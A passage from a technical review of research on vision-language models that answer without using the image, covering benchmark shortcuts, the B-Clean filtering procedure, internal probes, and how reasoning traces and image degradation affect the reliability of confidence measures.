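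Part of the accuracy above chance comes from legitimate inference rather than flaws in the tests. Some medical questions describe the patient's history, and a doctor could often narrow down the options from that alone. Other sources are less legitimate, such as test questions that leaked into training data. Telling Gemini-3-Pro the name of the benchmark raised its accuracy without images, which suggests it had learned something about that dataset. The instructions in the main experiment also named the benchmark, so they may have inflated the scores.

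How much the image improves accuracy depends heavily on the type of question. Ahmed and colleagues asked five models 4,751 questions with and without the images and averaged the results. With the image, accuracy rose from 12% to 89% on questions about scanned documents and from 9% to 84% on questions about text in photographs. It rose only from 61% to 74% on ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, and from 57% to 60% on MicroVQA.

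The three-point gain on MicroVQA is far below GPT-5.1's 18-point gain on the same benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues limited most of the models to 128 output tokens, which cut off longer answers, whereas Asadi and colleagues used extended reasoning. A small gain may therefore mean that the model had too few tokens to reason about the image, even if the question required the image.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

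In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions without their X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training.

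This is strong evidence against the benchmark as a measure of visual skill. It doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays, and the comparison with the radiologists isn't fair, because the text-only model had trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers and they had not. The model, a modern version of the question-only LSTM from the 2020 experiments, learned which answers tend to be right for which wordings.

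It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from those of models with access to the image, so a fluent description of an X-ray is poor evidence that a model used the X-ray.

### Telling a model to guess

When the team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without this notice in 23 subjects, lower in five, and the same in two.

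Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works in one of two modes, drawing on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if it had an image, and reasoning more cautiously from the text when told to guess. This matters for benchmark design because researchers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model to guess, and this method may miss many of them. The existence of two modes is less certain. The added instruction also asked for a reason for the answer, and telling a model to guess might simply reduce its effort. The team didn't examine GPT-5.1's internal activity and calls its account of the mechanism inferential.

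### Discarding the questions that models answer blind

The remedy in *Mirage* is a procedure called B-Clean. It has three main steps:

1. Give every model under comparison the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model got right.
3. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that are left.

As an optional extra, one can train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and remove what it gets right too.

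Asadi and colleagues applied the main steps of B-Clean with three models. This removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

Many of the removed questions may have been good. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With four options, it is 58%. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a flawless multiple-choice benchmark, and it would discard more with each model added to the comparison.

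Ahmed and colleagues checked the rule with their five models. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, whereas independent guessing would have flagged 70%. The rate can fall below chance because models tend to make the same mistakes and sometimes decline to answer. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images. The rule flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, which is better evidence of questions that don't need their image because chance plays almost no part in open-ended questions, apart from those with a yes-or-no answer.

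Scores on the questions that remain after B-Clean are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. B-Clean can lower a model's accuracy below chance because it removes every question the model answered correctly without the image. If the model gives the same answers with the images, it gets all the remaining questions wrong. B-Clean also tends to keep questions whose wording points to the wrong option or whose answer key is wrong.

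So the 46-point drop doesn't measure how much of GPT-5.1's accuracy came from shortcuts. The team presents B-Clean as a relative comparison among the models that took part in the cleaning. A model that did not take part would have an advantage, because nobody has removed the questions it can answer without the image.

### One answer for every object

Without an image, some models give the same answer whenever they are asked a given question. The 3D-reasoning study in which Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images tested three open models on pictures of computer-generated block structures. When the researchers removed the pictures and asked how many floors were visible, all three models always answered "3", which was correct for 43% of the objects.

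On another task, the models had to say whether a structure contained a column above a certain height. Each gave one fixed answer without the pictures, but they didn't all choose the same one:

| Model | Answer without images | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | always "no" | 77.0% | 89.6% | 86% |
| Gemma4-31B | always "yes" | 23.0% | 83.0% | 28% |
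| GLM-4.6V-Flash | always "yes" | 23.0% | 78.0% | 29% |

Qwen3.5-27B's fixed answer happened to be the common one, which makes the model seem far more dependent on shortcuts than the other two. The mirage score can therefore differ by a factor of three between models that behave the same way without an image. With images, Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate of the three.

On a symmetry task, the three models' accuracy was 56–58% and identical with and without the pictures. Without the pictures, the models answered "no" almost every time. Some individual answers may have changed even though accuracy did not.

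### Did the model ignore the image when it had one?

A correct answer without the image shows that the model didn't need the image, but not that the model ignored it when it was there. For example, a model can correctly answer that a banana is yellow without the image, because bananas usually are, and still use the image when it is provided.

Gemma4-31B got a perfect score without images by always choosing the third option. With the images it scored only 78%, so it must sometimes have chosen another option, which means the images changed some of its answers for the worse. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 185 more questions right with images than without, which would be very unlikely if it had ignored the images throughout.

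Replacing the image with a wrong one is a more informative test than removing it. If a model gives the same answer about a chest X-ray when shown another patient's X-ray instead, the details of the image probably didn't affect the answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built such a test from ten datasets. Each question comes with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from a different field, and a black image.

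Reported mirage rates for 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, range from 57.3% to 75.0%. These figures understate the problem because they count mirages as a share of all inputs, and a quarter of the inputs had the right image. The highest possible rate was therefore 75%. The models answered 76–100% of the inputs that lacked the right image.

Miah and colleagues also built a detector that releases or withholds an answer. It uses CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, to measure how closely parts of the image match the question at successive layers. Related images tend to match better in the later layers. On its own, the detector let through 10% of the invalid inputs and correctly sorted 83.5% of all inputs into related, unrelated and blank. Adding other signals, including the model's own assessment of the image, reduced the share of invalid inputs let through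 to 8–10%.

The detector checks whether the image is relevant to the question. It can catch a failed upload or a mixed-up file, but it can't detect whether the model used the image to answer, so it would pass the answer "yellow" for a photo of a green banana.

Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models to decline when the image doesn't fit. Each training question appeared with its proper image and with three invalid ones, for which the correct response was to say that the image was blank or didn't show what the question asked about. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of answers given as if the image supported them changed as follows, averaged over four training runs:

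| Image shown | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Wrong, different field | 23.7% | 3.5% |

Even before training, the model went along with the question much less often when it had a real but wrong image than when it had a black one, so its behaviour without an image is a poor guide to its behaviour with one. The absolute rates are probably too high, because they come from an AI judge and human reviewers agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts.

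Training also made the model fail to answer on more of the valid images (14.8%, up from 2.6%), although its overall accuracy on valid images stayed about the same.

In the team's control experiments, the model learned to decline mainly the kind of invalid input it was trained on. Further training on valid images alone raised the mirage rate on invalid inputs from 45% to 96%. When the team added black images to the training, the model stopped answering questions about black images but still answered 92% of questions paired with a wrong image.

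### Looking for mirages inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in a model's internal activity while the image is present. They needed examples of answers that ignore a visible image, but nobody can identify these from the output alone. As a stand-in, they labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer.

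They then reworded questions slightly until the same question and image produced both labels, and trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of answer apart. For a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the probes were right 72% of the time on radiology questions from VQA-RAD and 57–58% on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the answers' text reached 59%, 55% and 45% on the same three benchmarks, so wording explains part of the signal but apparently not all of it. They found no such signal in the vision encoder.

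A second type of probe used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, and reached 76–96%. This result is less impressive than it looks because the recorded activity covered the model's responses, and the labels came from comparing those same responses. If one response is a refusal, the probe can easily detect the difference.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two causes of mirages. One is "textual bias", where the model answers from the question and disregards the image. The other is a "spurious image", where the model forms a false visual representation and answers as if it were the picture. Cleaning up a benchmark's wording would help only with textual bias.

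Their main evidence is a measure of how much the question's text helps:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the questions made the correct answer more likely. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so they made it slightly less likely. Models still gave mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD, and 98% of those were to questions that an AI judge said a person couldn't answer without the image. The team takes this as a sign that VQA-RAD mirages come mostly from spurious images.

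VQA-RAD contains many yes-or-no questions, so a simpler possible explanation is that the model habitually answers "no", which requires no false image. PHI measures only support for the correct answer, so a strong prior for a wrong answer would also lower the score. The team presents the two causes as a hypothesis and says that testing it would require changing the model's internal activity.

A more basic weakness is that the method can mislabel an answer the model did base on the image. Without an X-ray, a model may say "no fracture" because most X-rays show none. If it then reads a normal X-ray correctly and says the same thing in similar words, the method would label that second answer mirage-like.

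Confidence could help here if it rises when the image confirms the prior, as in the rose example. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) builds on this idea. It notes that a confident, correct answer can rest entirely on priors, and that existing confidence measures don't separate such answers from those that depend on the image. It therefore trains a probe to estimate confidence from a model's internal activity. The probe receives each question with the real image and with a blacked-out copy, and is trained to give the real image a higher confidence score by a set margin.

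A probe could meet that requirement just by recognising a black image. This is a real concern because, in experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, a model trained to decline when the image was black still answered when given the wrong image. A harder test of the probe would use another patient's X-ray in place of the black image.

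## How written reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers

Many VLMs now write a reasoning trace first, then answer using that text as input, along with the image and the question. The trace can raise the probability of the answer without adding any information about the image.

Welch and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer is 2 inches and the model answers 3 inches, both with and without written reasoning. At each point in the reasoning trace, they computed the probability that the model would answer "3 inches" if it had to answer then. The probability rose sharply as the model settled on the wrong length, and it ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning.

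### Measuring whether confidence picks out the mistakes

The team tested four open models: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered the same questions both directly and after being told to think step by step. The questions came from four datasets. MathVista has mathematical problems with figures, MMMU-Pro-Vision has expert-level questions from many subjects, and OK-VQA has questions about photographs that also need general knowledge. The fourth, Oxford-IIIT Pet, has questions about the breed of a cat or dog. It served as a control because reasoning should help little with recognising a breed.

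They compared seven confidence measures. Three are based on the probability of the answer in a single run, including sequence probability, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. Two others average such probabilities over ten runs. The last two are agreement among the answers from ten runs and a self-check, which is the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct.

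Their main yardstick is the prediction rejection ratio. It measures how much the error rate falls when one discards the least confident answers first. Suppose a model gives five answers which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The table shows the error rate among the answers that remain:

| Answers discarded | By the model's confidence | In the best possible order | At random, on average |
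|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 33% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Summed over the rows, discarding answers in order of the model's confidence scores 102 points more than discarding them at random, and the best possible order scores 135 points more. The ratio is 102/135, or about 0.76. A perfect order gives 1, a random order gives 0 on average, and a negative ratio means the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

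Errors in the most confident answers lower the ratio the most, so it suits a study of confident mistakes. If the most confident answer were wrong instead of the third most confident, the ratio would fall to −0.36, while AUROC would fall only from 0.83 to 0.50.

### Better answers, less informative probabilities

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were as follows, with the figure for direct answers first and the figure with reasoning second:

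| Dataset | Accuracy | Ratio for sequence probability | Ratio for self-check | Ratio for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

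On MathVista, reasoning made the model more accurate but roughly halved the ratio for sequence probability. Agreement became about twice as good at identifying mistakes.

The other models followed the same pattern. Reasoning raised accuracy in only nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but it lowered the ratio for sequence probability in all 16. The ratio for agreement rose in all 12 combinations that did not involve pets.

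On pet breeds, agreement got worse at ranking answers in all four models. Welch and colleagues go too far in describing agreement as reliable across all datasets, and they don't explain this exception. The vision encoder may misrepresent the animal in the same way every time, so that ten separate traces describe the same features and arrive at the same wrong breed.

Agreement looks better on calibration. Its expected calibration error fell in all 16 combinations, including those with pets, while the error of sequence probability rose in 13. But agreement wasn't always the best choice for ranking. For the larger Qwen model on MathVista, the self-check had a ratio of 0.711 with reasoning, against 0.501 for agreement.

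Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason without being told to, scored 80.3% on MathVista, but the ratio for its sequence probability was 0.011, about what a random order would give. The ratio for agreement was 0.767. The extra training may account for part of the difference from the ordinary version, because the two models have different parameters.

### Why the probability rises

Welch and colleagues call the mechanism implicit answer conditioning. Once a reasoning trace has reached an answer, the final tokens are easy to predict from the trace, so their probability measures how well the answer fits the model's own text rather than how likely it is to be right.

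The probability of an answer before any trace exists is an average over all the traces the model might write:

P(answer | image, question) = Σ P(trace | image, question) × P(answer | image, question, trace)

Answer probability after reasoning is only the last factor, for the one trace the model happened to write. Agreement estimates the whole sum.

In the rose example, 59 photographs had a bluish signal, and for these the evidence warranted 76% confidence in "red" and 17% in "blue". Suppose the model writes a sentence naming the colour before it answers, and chooses the colour with those probabilities. It may then give the colour it named a probability of 0.99, though it has no new information about the rose. Over many runs, "red" still comes up about 76% of the time. The sentence rests on the same prior and the same image as a direct answer would, so treating it as further evidence counts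 both twice.

This account also predicts that agreement should rank answers somewhat worse than the answer probability when there is no reasoning trace, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of that probability. This happened in all 16 combinations. With reasoning, agreement ranked answers better than the probability did in 15 of the 16.

Averaging answer probabilities over ten runs doesn't correct this overconfidence. If six runs end in "red" and four in "blue", each at 0.99, the average is still 0.99, because it doesn't depend on whether the runs gave the same answer.

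If reasoning raised every probability without changing their order, the ratio would stay the same. Presumably the order gets worse because most probabilities end up close to 1, and the small differences that remain depend on things unrelated to correctness, such as how often the trace repeats the answer.

Several of the team's analyses support this. Traces that mentioned the final answer more often tended to have higher answer probabilities, even among wrong answers. Trace length can't explain the rise, because longer traces tended to have lower confidence. On MathVista, the probability of the final answer grew at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Some growth is expected because the measurement tracks whichever answer the trace ends with, but that doesn't explain why the rates are so similar for right and wrong answers.

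In a small experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 200 MathVista questions, then reasoned and answered again several times with its earlier replies still in the conversation. After just one round, the probability it assigned to its answer was close to 1.

Text-only models show related effects. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. This may be partly because confidence in right answers starts closer to 1 and has less room to rise.

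Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 language models and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six confidence signals. For the 8B model, the log-probability of the answer had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a higher probability lowered the predicted chance that the answer was correct. But for the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes. Each weight also depends on the other five signals, so the reversal doesn't mean that a higher probability on its own would predict a wrong answer.

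### Hiding the answer in the trace

Correlations between mentions and confidence leave the cause open, since a model may repeat an answer more often when it has better grounds for it. Welch and colleagues therefore edited the traces. For OK-VQA, they took 3,900 cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B's trace contained its final answer word for word, replaced every mention with a mask, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens instead. They did the same for MathVista. These are the ratios for sequence probability:

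| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer hidden | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens hidden | 0.210 | −0.032 |

The image, the question, the final answer and the rest of the trace stayed the same, so hiding mentions of the answer in the trace must have caused the improvement from 0.141 to 0.475. Hiding random tokens helped much less. On OK-VQA, reasoning therefore worsens the ranking mostly because the trace explicitly mentions the answer.

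On MathVista, hiding the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. This would fit the team's account, because a trace that contains "5 − 2" implies 3 even when the 3 is hidden. But hiding random tokens also did harm on MathVista, so the gaps may disturb the calculation.

The control is also an imperfect match, because the answer is usually one of the most informative words in a trace, whereas random tokens include many uninformative words such as "the". Hiding mentions of a rival answer would be a closer comparison.

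The experiment also does not explain why a trace ends in a wrong answer. The model in the opening example answered "3 inches" without any trace, so reasoning raised its confidence in a mistake it would have made anyway. The mistake may have come from misreading the picture or from a prior, and the masking cannot show which because it leaves the final answer fixed in both cases.

### Frequency in the trace and frequency in training

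The number of times an answer appears in a trace is not directly related to how often it is the answer in the training data. Welch and colleagues measured only mentions in the trace. A model could write "purple" six times while describing a banana and then give "purple" a probability of 0.99, even though hardly any bananas in its training data are purple.

A prior may also steer the trace towards "yellow", and the written word then raises the probability of that answer from 0.94 to 0.99. The final probability would be about the same if the model had read the colour correctly from the image and written it down. In the idealised rose example, comparing confidence with answer frequency could indicate what the image had contributed. This comparison no longer works after a trace, because the trace raises the probability of almost any answer to nearly 1.

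### Would agreement expose a shared prior?

Measuring agreement across traces avoids the inflation of confidence within a single trace, but all the traces come from one model with one prior. If the blind rose model generated traces that reflected its training data, about nine in ten would contain "this rose is red" even when the rose was blue. Agreement would then be about the same for every rose and couldn't help find the blue ones.

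The figures for repeated runs in *Vision Language Models are Biased* imply that the questions behind the wrong answers averaged at least 91% agreement.

Taking a majority vote over more samples doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows formally. If a model answers "four legs" with probability 0.6 and "five" with probability 0.4, and five is correct, the majority of three samples is wrong 65% of the time. With 101 samples, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Only about 60% of the samples would agree, however, which would still signal some doubt.

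A preference of this kind explains much of the agreement on wrong answers in text-only models. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some of a model's runs to estimate its preferences among the wrong answers to each question. They then simulated independent votes from those preferences and compared them with the other runs. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement in runs where the majority was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on competition mathematics. The method can't identify where a preference comes from, so bias in the training data is only one possible cause.

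Reasoning may strengthen such leanings. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of math problems, reasoning raised this chance from 38% to 51%. The chance also rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five datasets. Agreement ranked answers slightly worse with reasoning on, and its AUROC on MATH-500 fell from 0.952 to 0.918. The opposite happened with VLMs on MathVista, possibly because the language model apparently still wrote out solutions with its reasoning mode off, whereas the VLMs gave bare answers.

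Agreement can still be useful for VLMs. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) asked three small models whether particular objects were present in photographs. Agreement over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.78–0.81, while the probability of the answer had an AUROC of only 0.53–0.55. The size of this gap is surprising because, if the models replied with a single "yes" or "no", agreement should be little more than a rough estimate of that probability, as it was for direct answers in the study by Welch and colleagues.

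Comparing different models could expose a prior that only one of them has. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that the errors a language model repeats in every sample often differ between models, and that signals from a second model helped to detect them. Scattered errors became rarer in larger models, but these repeated errors did not. However, in an exploratory comparison on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some of their confident mistakes. Shared pretraining biases or faulty questions could explain this. A fact as widespread as the number of legs on a dog is probably in every large model's training data, so a second model may well have the same prior.

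None of these studies changed a VLM's prior and then measured agreement, so the claim that agreement would miss many errors from a shared prior is an inference, though a well-supported one. One could test it by adding a sentence about what is normally true, as Vankadaru and DuTell did, and checking whether the model then gives the familiar answer more consistently.

### When the model's own text outweighs the image

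Written reasoning could also make a model attend less to the image. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports that multimodal reasoning models pay less attention to the image and more to text than the models they are based on. This is partly because attention weights add up to one, which means a long reasoning trace leaves a smaller share for everything else.

However, written reasoning can improve a model's use of the image while making its final probability less informative. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found that models answered more consistently across pairs of altered images when they reasoned first. It also found, by cutting the traces short, that the correct answer was often available before the reasoning ended. Alzahrani and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning made models rely more on the image when counting.

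A method from Los Alamos National Laboratory tries to detect when a model relies too much on its own earlier words. The laboratory announced it in *Seeing or guessing?* (2026), and the work itself is in *PAS*, by Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025). PAS stands for Prelim Attention Score, where the "prelim" is the text the model has generated so far. When the model names an object, the score adds up the attention that this word gives to all the earlier output tokens, averaged over the attention heads of one layer, by default the first:

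PAS = (1/H) × Σ over heads Σ over earlier output tokens of the attention weight

Here H is the number of heads. If a model writes "bottle" and gives 50% of its attention to its own earlier words, 20% to the image and 30% to the rest of the input, the score is 0.5. A higher score means a greater chance that the image contains no bottle.

The score is based on the idea that an invented object should depend little on the image. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues express this dependence as mutual information, a difference in entropy. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same gain as a training reward, but without taking the earlier output into account. To estimate the entropy without the image, Hoang-Xuan's team averaged the model's predictions over a set of other images. For a dataset with 80 kinds of object, this takes 80 extra runs of the model per prediction. PAS needs no extra runs, because the model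 already computes its attention weights.

In the main tests, three older models with seven billion parameters each described photographs in detail. PAS distinguished invented objects from real ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the entropy difference and 0.62 for the probability of the object's token. So a model can name an absent object with high probability even when its attention pattern contains some sign of the mistake.

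It's less clear that the score detects reliance on the model's own text. On one of the two datasets, attention to the earlier output had an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.847 for attention to the instruction and 0.821 for attention to the image. Since the attention weights add up to one, a change in any of them affects the others. Total attention to the earlier output also tends to grow as a description gets longer, so PAS may partly reflect how late an object appears. Comparing objects mentioned at the same point in a description would separate this effect from reliance on the text.

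*Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (2026) reports that hallucinations occur when earlier output tokens have little influence on the next one, which seems to be the opposite pattern. It measures this influence by combining attention weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change in a weight would alter the prediction. A word may receive a lot of attention and still have little effect, so both findings could be correct.

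The laboratory's press release, which also appeared as the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Seeing Or Guessing?* (2026), suggests that PAS could eventually support reliability checks in medical imaging. But Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested only whether objects in a description existed, and left visual question answering for later work. Reasoning traces may be a particularly hard case because a final answer that follows one will probably draw heavily on earlier text even when every step is correct. A high score therefore might not distinguish an answer based on the image from one based on a prior.

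## Stated and internal confidence on degraded photographs

Blurring or darkening a photograph weakens the visual evidence without changing the question. As the photograph gets worse, a model that relies on the image should become less confident in its answer, but a model that answers from a prior need not.

A strong prior complicates this test. Take the blue rose again, with 45 red roses in the training data for every blue one, and ignore all other colours. If a clear photograph favours blue by 4,500 to 1, the model should answer "blue" with 99% confidence. As blur weakens the evidence, confidence in the preferred answer should fall and then rise again:

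| Evidence for blue | Preferred answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 to 1 | blue | 99% |
| 45 to 1 | tie | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | red | 82% |
| none | red | 98% |

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example of this drift in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. As they added noise to a photograph of a black banana, "black" became less likely and the models came to favour "yellow" and "green". High confidence on a degraded photograph is therefore hard to interpret unless all the answers were about equally likely before the model saw it.

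### GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested these three models, which newer ones have long superseded. They used 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 hard questions about scenes in Japan, and 13 counting questions. They showed each photograph unaltered and with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They checked the more than 3,700 answers by hand.

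For the easy and hard questions, the prompt asked for a confidence between 0 and 100%. Most stated confidences were 80% or higher. On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased while stated confidence stayed fairly stable, and average confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of damage. In one case, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After moderate noise was added, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On the hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly.

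For the counting questions, the models had to give a 95% confidence interval for the true number. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the intervals contained it. Coverage was already this low on the undamaged photographs, so degradation had little room to reduce it further.

Refusals may make stated confidence look more stable than it was. The models sometimes declined to answer questions about badly damaged images, and the team excluded those cases when calculating accuracy and confidence. If a model declines when it is least sure, only its more confident answers are counted. GPT-4V refused more hard questions than any other model and also had the lowest calibration error.

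The study measured calibration but not ranking quality. The team also had no access to the models' token probabilities, so it couldn't compare stated confidence with answer probability.

### Two small models and 100 photographs of food

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in two open models of about two billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model received 100 photographs of food and chose among four dish names, one correct and three picked at random. Without any visual information, a model would be right about 25% of the time, and its confidence should also be about 25%.

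The six kinds of damage were JPEG compression, motion blur, low light with added noise, glare, rotation, and resampling, which shrinks a photograph and enlarges it again. Each had three levels of severity. Including the clean photographs, there were 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

Ferdous computed answer probability as the plain average of the answer's token probabilities. The prompt for stated confidence showed an example reply with a confidence of 85 and asked for the same format. SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of fifteen trial attempts, so the comparison uses only Qwen2-VL.

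Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged 0.87–0.90 in every condition. The paper's main finding is that stated confidence detected errors at about chance level, while the model's answer probability detected them with an AUROC of up to 0.99.

The 0.99 comes from four conditions in which the model got only one or two of the 100 answers wrong: mild and moderate compression, moderate motion blur and moderate rotation. With one error, an AUROC of 0.99 means nearly all the right answers had a higher probability than the wrong one. Stated confidence scored 1.00 in three of these conditions, and the paper gives no figure for the fourth.

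The conditions with at least five errors are more informative:

| Condition | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Moderate resampling | 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Moderate glare | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe resampling | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
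| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Across all conditions with a reported value, the median AUROC is 0.96 for answer probability and about 0.60 for stated confidence. The gap is real for this model on these photographs, though "at chance" slightly understates how well stated confidence performs. The abstract's range for answer probability, 0.92–0.99, leaves out several lower values.

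Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions because the confidence intervals don't overlap. I put little weight on this, since the model made exactly one error in each condition. The intervals come from resampling the same 100 answers, so they don't account for where a different error would have ranked. The consistent direction of the difference in the first seven rows of the table is better evidence.

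Severe low light reversed the result. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average answer probability by 0.06. This condition accounts for 78 of the model's 143 errors in the whole study, so answer probability was least useful in the condition that produced most of the errors. SmolVLM's accuracy fell to 42% in the same condition, with an average answer probability of 0.84. Its AUROC was 0.54, compared with a median of 0.75 over all conditions.

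Averaging over tokens may explain part of this high confidence on dark photographs. If the first token of a dish name gets a probability of 0.40 and two more tokens follow almost automatically at 0.99 each, the average is 0.79. The first token's probability alone might have indicated lower confidence.

Rescaling the stated confidence increased the calibration error in severe low light from 0.65 to 0.76. The correction was fitted on clean photographs and raised the usual stated confidence of 0.9 towards 0.99, which suited conditions where accuracy was 99%.

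### The same test with a larger model

In a follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), Ferdous repeated the test with a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. It ran at 4-bit precision, which stores each parameter more coarsely to save memory. These are averages over the 19 conditions:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, full precision | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
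| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The gap persists in the larger model, but the effect of size is unclear. Ferdous concludes that the gap widens with size, because it grows from 0.19 in the small 4-bit model to 0.29 in the larger one. But the small model at full precision has the largest gap of all, 0.39, and there is no 7B model at full precision to compare it with.

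The follow-up results also cast doubt on the earlier collapse in accuracy in severe low light. The full-precision 2B model now got 60% right in that condition, compared with 22% before. The follow-up scoring accepts a bare dish name as an answer, while the first study may have marked such replies wrong. Counting right answers as errors would also have lowered the model's AUROC. However, the model stated a confidence in 99% of its follow-up replies, so bare dish names seem too rare to explain the whole difference.

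The 7B model's answer probability fell in low light, much as it should. Ferdous set a cut-off that let the model answer 90% of the clean photographs, then applied the same cut-off to the degraded ones. In severe low light, only 39% of the answers passed, and none of them was wrong. For the 4-bit 2B model under severe glare, 65% of the answers passed, including wrong answers to 12% of all the photographs.

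### Whether current models show the same gap

Neither degradation study covers the leading models of late 2026, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on all of them. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which do not expose token probabilities. On questions about poor-quality photographs taken by blind people, these models refused to answer 51% and 46% of the time, compared with 1–2% on clear items. A refusal can be a useful warning, but a test that makes the model choose one of four dishes can't record it.

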